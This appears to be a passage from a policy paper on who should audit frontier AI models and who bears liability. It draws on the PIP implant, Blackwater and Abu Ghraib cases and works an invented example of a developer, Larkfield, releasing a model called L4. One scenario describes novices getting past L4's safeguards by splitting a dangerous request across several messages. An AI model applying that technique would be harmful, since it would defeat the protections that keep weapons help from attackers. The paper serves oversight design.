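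German patients lost their claims against TÜV, which counts more than 240 German rulings in its favour, the last in September 2023. TÜV says the courts agreed unanimously that it had done its job. That overstates its victory, because it leaves out the Bundesgerichtshof's 2020 ruling on a health insurer's claim for the cost of operations on 26 women. The judges held that the women had no rights under TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get its products onto the market, not to protect patients. But they also held that the German law on medical devices does protect patients, so a careless notified body could be liable to them in tort. They sent the case back to a lower court. If TÜV is right that every German claim has now failed, no claimant has been paid on that ground.

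French courts looked harder at what TÜV's auditors could have seen. The Cour d'appel in Aix-en-Provence (2021) found that PIP's purchases from its only authorised gel supplier plainly didn't match the number of implants it made. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004 and that the auditors could have found these figures in its accounts. It held that the figures justified a surprise visit. TÜV's French subsidiary was also at fault because its auditors had played down serious problems in their reports and grown steadily closer to PIP. Women outside the EU could claim too. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable.

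The French claimants took a long time to win. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 1,700 women €3,400 each as a first instalment. *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2015) reports that TÜV had paid €5.8 million by the time an appeal court cleared it. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018, and the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) then awarded provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000. In 2023, thirteen years after the fraud came to light, thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way and the remaining disputes went to another court, in Lyon.

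The French approach suits AI well because it holds auditors responsible for following up on the evidence they have, not for seeing through every deception. Suppose Larkfield tells its auditor that it ran 10,000 safety tests on L4, but its computing bills cover only about 1,000. An auditor who saw both figures and asked no questions would be in the same position as TÜV's inspectors, but one who received convincing forged records of all 10,000 tests, with matching bills, would not.

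### Surprise visits after 2017

The EU closed part of this gap with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Notified bodies now have to make unannounced visits and check samples of finished devices against the approved documents. The original text sets a minimum of one surprise visit every five years and requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the risk. (The EU has amended the regulation since, so anyone copying these duties should check the current version.)

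An AI auditor could do the equivalent remotely by opening an ordinary customer account, putting test questions to L4, and comparing the answers with those of the version that Larkfield submitted. One check every five years would be far too few, since Larkfield may change L4 every few weeks. Surprise checks on models that only Larkfield's staff use would be harder, because the auditor would need standing access to the company's systems.

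### Twenty years after Abu Ghraib

TÜV worked for the company it inspected. A contractor that works for the government may claim some of the state's legal protection, which gives victims another obstacle. Cases from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan show how long this can delay a decision on who is responsible.

On 16 September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater protecting American diplomats opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad, killing 14 civilians according to American prosecutors and 17 according to Iraqi investigators. A judge dismissed the first charges because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards had to make to keep their jobs. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury convicted four guards in 2014. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. Blackwater had settled several civil claims in 2010, but no court convicted the company itself over the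 shootings.

The Abu Ghraib case took even longer. American soldiers abused prisoners there in 2003 and 2004, and Army investigators found that contractors working as interrogators and interpreters had taken part. Courts-martial convicted soldiers, but prosecutors charged no contractors. Former prisoners sued, and in 2009 the D.C. Circuit threw out one group of claims in *Saleh v. Titan*. Another suit, filed in 2008 against CACI, which had supplied interrogators, reached a verdict in November 2024, about twenty years after the abuse. The jury ordered CACI to pay three men $42 million. CACI denied responsibility and appealed.

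### Defences that contractors borrow from the state

Contractors have relied on three defences in cases like these, and the Supreme Court dealt with all of them in 2026.

*Yearsley* (1940) concerned a company that built dikes in the Missouri River for the government and washed away part of a farm. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for carrying out what the government validly authorised. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, immigration detainees said that a private detention company, GEO, had made them clean without pay and punished refusal with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. A lower court found that the government hadn't instructed GEO to do this in its contract. GEO argued that the *Yearsley* defence was an immunity, so it could appeal before trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, according to the opinion on FindLaw, because *Yearsley* protects a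 contractor only if it acted lawfully, which is decided at trial. Contractors can therefore no longer use this defence to delay a trial by appealing early. This case was still delayed considerably, since the detainees had sued in 2014.

*Boyle* (1988) protects suppliers of equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, a design the government had required. A manufacturer has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

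Lower courts created the broadest defence. Federal law keeps the government immune from claims arising from combat, and some courts extended this immunity to contractors working under military command, even ones who had disobeyed their instructions. The D.C. Circuit used this reasoning to rule against the Abu Ghraib prisoners. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising an Afghan worker at Bagram Airfield. In 2016 the worker killed five people with a bomb he had built there using tools he didn't need for his job. The Army concluded that Fluor had broken its rules on escorting and supervising such workers. The Court held that a wounded soldier, Winston Hencely, could sue under state law because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Hencely still has to prove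 his case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* reports that the Court also refused to treat the Constitution's war powers as a bar to all such claims.

Justice Alito's dissent warns that the trial could require sensitive documents and testimony from commanders, because Fluor planned to blame the military for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Secret AI tests would raise the same problem, since a contractor sued over a classified test of L4 might blame the government's instructions and demand to see the files. A court would need a way to examine them in private.

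The rulings make careless contractors easier to sue, but they leave a gap when the instructions are bad. Suppose CAISI tells a laboratory to run 30 specified tasks on L4, and the laboratory does so, but the tasks miss a serious danger. The laboratory can probably rely on *Yearsley*, and the government can probably rely on its immunity for discretionary decisions, which covers official choices about policy. That leaves only Larkfield to answer for the harm. An agency that writes very detailed instructions gains control over its contractor but also takes over much of the contractor's legal responsibility, so the law should say who compensates the victims when those instructions are bad.

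An auditor that Larkfield hires cannot claim it was following government instructions, so it would usually need protection from lawsuits under a statute such as the FRONTIER Act, which shields licensed IVOs.

### What the wartime commission found

Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to study contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that the government had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud, out of about $206 billion spent on contracts and grants. The range is so wide because the government's records were poor.

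The commission also thought agencies relied too heavily on the inherently governmental test, which doesn't tell them whether it is wise to contract out the work it permits. The commission wanted officials to consider the risks as well, including whether they could supervise the contractor and what would happen to the mission if the contractor failed. Hiring a contractor to guard a convoy, for example, might be lawful but unwise in a city where one mistake could turn residents against the Americans.

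This is close to the "principal-agent" test that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy rejected the same year. For frontier AI, the assessment should include the risk that no one could compensate the victims of a careless test.

### Whom an AI auditor should owe a duty

American courts have long hesitated to hold auditors liable for careless work to people who did not hire them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligence over accounts it had relied on. The judges feared that one slip could expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. Courts are more willing to find a duty when carelessness causes physical injury. Many follow a rule that someone who takes on a safety task for one party may owe reasonable care to the people it protects.

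A victim of L4 might persuade a court to apply that rule to Larkfield's auditor, but would also have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented the harm. Even without the shield, this could be very difficult under the FRONTIER Act, because an unfavourable report from an IVO doesn't stop a release. The IVO could argue that Larkfield would have sold L4 anyway.

There are reasonable arguments for shielding auditors from liability. Many evaluators are small non-profits, and a lawsuit could close one down even if the evaluator won. Those that stayed open might write reports too cautious to be useful. No auditor can promise that a model is safe, so many reasonable judgements would look careless in hindsight.

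As PIP shows, a complete shield could leave victims uncompensated, since the certifier may be the only party with any money left. A narrower shield would protect an honest judgement that turned out to be wrong. It would leave the auditor liable up to a fixed limit for skipping promised work or ignoring clear warning signs, and without limit for inventing results. Courts can usually decide whether an auditor ran a test or followed up on a strange invoice, but they are badly placed to decide whether its estimate of catastrophic risk was reasonable.

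### Insuring against billion-dollar harms

No auditor could pay for a catastrophe. After the 2018 French ruling, the PIP victims' lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that €15,000 for each of the 400,000 women would come to €6 billion, about a thousand times what TÜV had paid in the first instalment. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of property damage. If a small IVO bought $50 million of liability insurance, the policy would cover 5% of that.

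A legislature should still require the insurance, which has two modest benefits. It gives auditors a reason to be careful, since careless ones will pay higher premiums or find no insurer, and it provides some compensation in smaller cases. Unlike PIP's policy, it should cover harm in every country where people use the model.

The rest has to come from the developer and, beyond what the developer can pay, from a common fund. American nuclear operators have such a system under the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant carries private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, all the operators contribute. Frontier developers could do the same, although there are few of them and some may be short of cash when they have to contribute. The developer should still be liable first. If Larkfield could pass its liability to an auditor with $50 million of insurance, it would have less reason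 to make L4 safe.

### Records, appeals and bad news

The victims also need evidence. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it doesn't cover private companies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the public had no right to raw data from a federally funded diabetes study, because the researchers had kept the data and the agency had never obtained it. If an auditor keeps the logs of its tests on L4, a journalist can't use the Act to get them. Even if the agency receives a report, it may withhold it under the Act's exemption for trade secrets.

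A law can avoid this by listing what the agency must publish: the scope of the audit, the methods, the conclusions, any disagreement within the audit team, and a description of what the developer removed. The auditor should have to keep its other records for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, and courts as well as regulators should be able to demand them. A judge can read in private the details of attacks on safeguards that are too dangerous to publish.

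A wrong audit can harm the developer too. If an auditor misreads a test and reports that L4 helps novices make weapons, Larkfield could lose customers before anyone corrects the mistake. Larkfield should have a short period, perhaps ten days, to point out factual errors, and then the right to ask officials to review the finding. The agency should receive the original finding on the first day so that the developer can't use an appeal to keep it quiet. The law should also bar developers from suing an auditor over an honest opinion, because most evaluators, unlike Larkfield, couldn't afford years of litigation.

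Individual auditors need protection as well. USIS, the background-check contractor, allegedly fired the manager who refused to release unreviewed cases. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have banned retaliation against employees and independent contractors who reported "AI violations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That term covered breaches of federal law on AI, but many of the problems an auditor might have to report don't break any law. Such a clause might not protect an evaluator who warned officials that L4 had failed the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, for example. The protection should cover any good-faith report to the responsible agency about a serious risk. It should also cover the audit organisation, since Larkfield could punish a whole team by ending its access.

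### What a certificate should do in court

Apart from whether victims can sue the auditor, a certificate may affect their claim against the developer. Lawmakers have considered three ways it could do so.

| Legal effect | What happens if a victim sues Larkfield over L4 | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The court decides whether Larkfield took reasonable care, and no law gives the certificate special weight | Larkfield stays fully responsible | Developers have little reason to volunteer for an audit |
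| Evidence of due care | The certificate helps Larkfield, but the victim can still win | It rewards a real audit and allows for a bad one | A jury may trust the certificate too much |
| Shield from tort claims | The victim loses if the certificate covers the claim | Developers know where they stand and have a strong reason to seek certification | Victims bear the cost of a wrong audit |

According to Weil, certification under Connecticut's pilot would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The abandoned version of California's SB 813 would have shielded certified companies from liability.

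Supporters of a liability shield reasonably complain that nobody knows how courts will treat a developer whose customer misuses a model. A company that took every sensible precaution might still face ruinous claims, so it might keep a useful model off the market. If the law required a demanding audit in exchange for certainty about liability, the public could gain more safety than occasional lawsuits would produce.

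Leicht, the policy writer, replies in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the bargain works only as long as developers fear ordinary liability. Clearer and fairer law would give them less reason to seek a certificate, so a state that relies on certificates has a reason to leave the law unclear and unfair. He also doubts that financial liability deters people who believe they are about to transform the world. If he is right, a shield from lawsuits won't attract those developers either.

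The stronger objection is that a liability shield removes a check on the auditor. Lawsuits let victims obtain internal documents, which may be how anyone learns that an audit was careless. If a state combined SB 813's old shield for developers with the FRONTIER Act's shield for IVOs, a person injured after a wrong audit might have no one to sue.

Treating the certificate as evidence is the best of the three options, provided the victim can see the full audit report and challenge it. The certificate should count only for the version of the model and the risks that the auditor examined, so a clean biological test shouldn't help Larkfield defend itself over a cyberattack. The certificate should not count at all if Larkfield misled the auditor. Where audits are compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act's would be, developers need no reward for having one, so the case for giving a certificate special legal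 weight is much weaker.

### Who investigates when both may be at fault

Before a court can divide the blame, someone has to find out what happened. The developer and the auditor each have reasons to blame the other, and the agency that licensed the auditor may have made mistakes too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO that had approved L4 might end up investigating itself.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a better model. It investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, but it can't write safety rules or impose fines. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's work. It used that freedom to criticise the Coast Guard's inspection programme after the cargo ship El Faro sank.

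The board gets technical help by making the companies and agencies involved "parties" to an investigation. Boeing's engineers may help examine a Boeing aircraft, for example, but lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the board alone decides on the probable cause. This gives a small agency expertise it could not employ itself, at some risk to its independence. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information about a mid-air door-plug failure after the company discussed the investigation with journalists.

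An AI incident board could work in a similar way:

1. Larkfield reports that someone has got past L4's safeguards. The board orders Larkfield, its auditor and the licensing agency to preserve their logs and messages.
2. The board's staff replay the incident on the same version of L4. Larkfield and the auditor each supply engineers to explain their systems.
3. The investigators compare what the auditor saw with what Larkfield had. This shows whether Larkfield hid the weakness, the auditor overlooked it, or the agency approved a test that could never have found it.
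4. The board publishes its findings and recommendations, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The agency has 90 days to reply, as the Transportation Secretary does now.

The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had few of these powers.

Federal law keeps the transport safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which encourages witnesses to be frank. An AI law could copy this, as long as victims can still use the underlying facts and documents. The transport board also gives up the lead to the FBI if an accident looks like a deliberate crime. Many AI disasters would involve a criminal who misused a model, so an AI board with the same rule might lose its most important cases. It should be able to study the audit while the police look for the attacker. The law would have to settle in advance how prosecutors may use statements the board compels, because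 compelled statements nearly ended the Nisour Square prosecution.

A permanent staff of 15 would cost about $5 million a year, not counting computing power, at the think tank IFP's estimate of $350,000 per specialist. The board could borrow more people from the national laboratories after a major incident, but it couldn't use anyone who had worked on the audit. The board shouldn't be part of CAISI or the Under Secretary's office, since either may have approved the test that failed.

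## A worked example: dividing the work for one model

The tests of delegation can give conflicting results for the same task, so this section applies all of them to one release. In this example, Larkfield, the invented developer, is preparing to sell L4 under rules like those in the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill. Larkfield has earned $8 billion and spent $20 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, which puts it in the bill's top tier. It needs an annual compliance audit and an IVO, the licensed private body that judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

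Also assume the rules are stricter than the bill's. An agency assigns auditors by lottery from a pool of six, pays them from a levy on developers, and can repeat any of their work. If it catches an auditor being careless, it takes back the whole fee. Auditors are liable for up to $50 million if they skip promised work or ignore clear warnings.

### The plan for L4

Every number in this table is an assumption.

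| | Compliance audit | Classified nuclear test | Adequacy judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 private auditors | 6 national-laboratory specialists and 2 federal reviewers | 10 IVO staff |
| Working days | 60 | 15 | 120 |
| Access | Unredacted records, test logs and staff | L4 without safeguards, on government computers | Records, staff, and L4 with and without safeguards; only a summary of the classified results |
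| Amount of work | 300 checks | 200 questions | 400 tests and a risk estimate |
| What officials repeat | 60 checks | The marking of 50 answers | 50 tests and the risk estimate |
| Public staff time | 30 person-days | 120 person-days, for the whole test | 80 person-days |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and that one with continuous access might cost several million dollars a year. The example therefore assumes fees of $1 million for the compliance audit and $2 million for six months of the IVO's work. Fifteen working days for the nuclear test would be generous by recent standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks.

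Public staff would spend 230 person-days on L4, about a year's work for one specialist. That would cost about $350,000 at IFP's rate, excluding computing power. Finding the staff would be harder than paying them, because the agency needs biologists, nuclear specialists and software engineers who are all free in the same few months.

### The compliance audit is a likely yes

The compliance report has no legal effect of its own, since the Attorney General would have to sue over any violation. Officials can detect most errors because each check compares a record with a promise. They repeat the 20 checks that matter most to the auditor's conclusion and 40 chosen at random from the other 280. If the auditor got 15 of those 280 wrong, officials would have a 91% chance of repeating at least one of them, but only a 14% chance if the auditor got just one wrong.

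The lottery and the levy stop Larkfield from rewarding a lenient auditor. Two officials can do the repeats in three weeks, and they need to understand test logs but not weapons. The records contain trade secrets but few state secrets, so the auditors can read them at Larkfield's offices. A court can decide fairly easily whether an auditor did a check it was paid to do.

The bill provides for weaker supervision. It does not require compliance auditors to hold a licence, and it gives officials no express right to repeat the auditors' checks, so a legislature would have to add that right.

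An auditor might miss that Larkfield tested the wrong version of L4. Larkfield promised to run its biological tests on the version that it sells, but it ran them, trained the model for another two weeks, and prepared the newer version for release. The auditor saw a recent date on the test report and recorded a pass. An official could find the mistake by comparing the version number in the test log with the one in the release record.

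### The classified nuclear test is a likely no

Procurement law would probably let a contractor run this test, because putting 200 questions to L4 and marking the answers is fact-finding. But errors in the marking scheme would be hard to detect, because only other cleared specialists can find them. If Larkfield paid the markers, the agency would have to repeat much of their work before trusting them.

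Here "no" means that an auditor working for Larkfield shouldn't do the test. It doesn't mean that everyone involved must be a federal employee, since most of the national laboratories' specialists work for contractors. The two federal reviewers re-mark 50 answers without seeing the first marks, and they sign the result.

Leaving the test to the government doesn't guarantee that it will be done well. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Gold that only government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether models might leak classified information, but that CAISI hasn't been used to its full potential. Three agencies share the job of setting up classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Brennan Center reports that one of them, the cybersecurity agency CISA, has lost a third of its staff.

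Victims of a careless public test may also run into the government's immunity, so the law should provide compensation separately.

Suppose the markers score each of L4's answers separately and find none dangerous. Seven of the answers each contain a harmless-looking fragment, and together these fragments give an attacker information they couldn't find elsewhere. A reviewer who marked the answers as a set might notice this, but an outsider would have no opportunity to do so.

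### The adequacy judgement needs both sides

Suppose the IVO finds that 1% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon defeat L4's safeguards. Officials repeat the tests and also get 1%. To estimate the danger, the IVO assumes two capable attackers a year, a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker who gets through will cause a disaster, and a loss of $1 trillion if that happens. It expects L4 to bring $10 billion in benefits a year.

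If each attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The expected loss is then about $1.9 billion a year, and L4 passes the bill's benchmark, which weighs benefits against risk. If each attacker makes 1,000 attempts, nearly every attacker gets through. The expected loss rises to about $20 billion a year, and L4 fails the benchmark with the same safeguards.

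The IVO may lawfully give its opinion because the opinion doesn't block the release. Repeating the tests can't show how many attempts the IVO should assume, so who chooses the IVO matters much more than who chooses the compliance auditor. A court would also struggle to say whether assuming ten attempts was negligent. Supervisors can require the IVO to state its assumptions, but officials need their own biologists and security specialists to judge whether those assumptions are realistic. The IVO also sees only a summary of the nuclear results, so only officials can weigh all the risks together.

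The IVO should therefore measure how often the safeguards fail and recommend a conclusion, while officials choose the assumptions that decide the result and approve or reject the conclusion. The hardest problem to catch would be an honest mistake in which the IVO assumes ten attempts to get past the safeguards, officials accept that number without thinking about it, and six months later someone writes a program that makes thousands.

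### An ambiguous warning

Ten days before the release, the IVO finishes a trial in which novices plan laboratory work. With L4's help, 9 of 20 complete the task, compared with 4 of 20 without it. If L4 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The numbers in this scenario are assumptions unless a source is named.

The IVO argues over the result for four days before determining that L4 poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its 72-hour deadline for telling the Secretary of Commerce starts only then. If it uses all 72 hours, the Secretary receives the evidence three days before the release.

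**If the agency has ten qualified staff**, they can do 30 person-days of work in those three days, more than the roughly 18 that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators had planned to stay only two days and used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. An agency would need a computing budget ready in advance.

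The bill entitles the agency to the IVO's full report and supporting material. It gives no express right to query the model, so this example assumes that Larkfield lets the agency do so. The agency's staff read the records of the nine successful novices and find that six got past the safeguards by splitting one request across several messages. When the staff try this themselves, L4 gives the dangerous step in 31 of 50 attempts. It refuses every time they ask for the step directly.

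The Secretary can now act on a specific fault instead of a doubtful statistic. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends the public release, lets Larkfield's safety staff keep working on L4, and states what the company must repair. Once Larkfield has fixed the fault and the agency's staff have confirmed the fix, the Secretary must lift the order. If the staff had found that the novices succeeded by copying a published protocol, the Secretary could have let the release go ahead.

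**If the agency has no qualified staff**, its lawyers receive the same report but can do little more than read the conclusion. Suppose the Secretary relies on that conclusion and suspends the release. Larkfield asks for a hearing the same day, and its biologists point out that the result could easily be due to chance. The Secretary must show adequate evidence, but the government's only expert is the IVO, which is defending its own trial.

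Time is also short. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, or until seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. Larkfield can cut the maximum to 37 days by asking for a hearing immediately. If the order lapses before the Secretary issues a final one, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same release unless the facts are materially different. An agency that acts before it understands the evidence could therefore lose its best chance to stop a dangerous model.

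If the Secretary waits instead, L4 goes on sale with the fault. The agency could order a second IVO to repeat the trial, which might take less than 37 days. But if the two IVOs disagreed, nobody at the agency could tell which was right.

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 raised some of the same problems. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes reports that Amazon's chief executive warned on a Thursday of a way around the model's safeguards. By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's chief executive argued that the bypass was narrow, while a White House adviser said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model.

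The department used an export control letter that, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. DW reports that the Commerce Secretary later said in a letter that the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively.

The government did employ people who could have examined the bypass. CAISI had roughly 30 staff, but according to Gold, after an announcement in May the White House had told it to step back and not even meet with other agencies. Ten qualified staff would have helped Larkfield's regulator only if the Secretary had listened to them, which the bill doesn't require.

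### Changing one assumption at a time

If Larkfield picks its auditors, officials should treat the adequacy report as the company's case and make the full judgement themselves. Larkfield could interview all six IVOs and hire one that assumes ten attempts per attacker, and the report would be truthful and every repeated test would match. A private auditor can still do the compliance audit, although officials might double their repeats to 120. The government keeps the nuclear test. Letting companies pick their auditors is close to current practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) finds that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select.

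*Only two IVOs exist.* Suppose one of them recently advised Larkfield. The lottery then has only one eligible entrant, and the agency can't withdraw that IVO's licence without leaving Larkfield with none. The adequacy result changes again. The IVO can still run tests, but officials shouldn't rely on its recommendation unless a public team can take over the work. The other two results hold, because ordinary audit firms could learn to do most of the compliance checks and the nuclear test never depended on the IVOs.

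*Auditors have no liability.* Suppose the IVO can save $400,000 by not following up a warning sign, and officials have a 10% chance of noticing. Its expected loss is $200,000 of its $2 million fee, so it gains by being careless. A 1% chance of paying the full $50 million in damages would add $500,000 to the expected loss, which would then exceed the savings. Without liability, officials would need a better than 20% chance of noticing to remove the incentive, or they would have to make the adequacy judgement themselves. The bill is close to this case, because it shields licensed IVOs from all claims except those for death or serious injury, and even those require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

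The compliance audit would still be safe to delegate without liability because officials repeat so many of the checks. An auditor who saved $200,000 by skipping work and got 15 checks wrong would have a 91% chance of losing a $1 million fee. If the agency also stopped repeating checks, that auditor would have almost nothing to lose, and the audit would no longer be safe to delegate.
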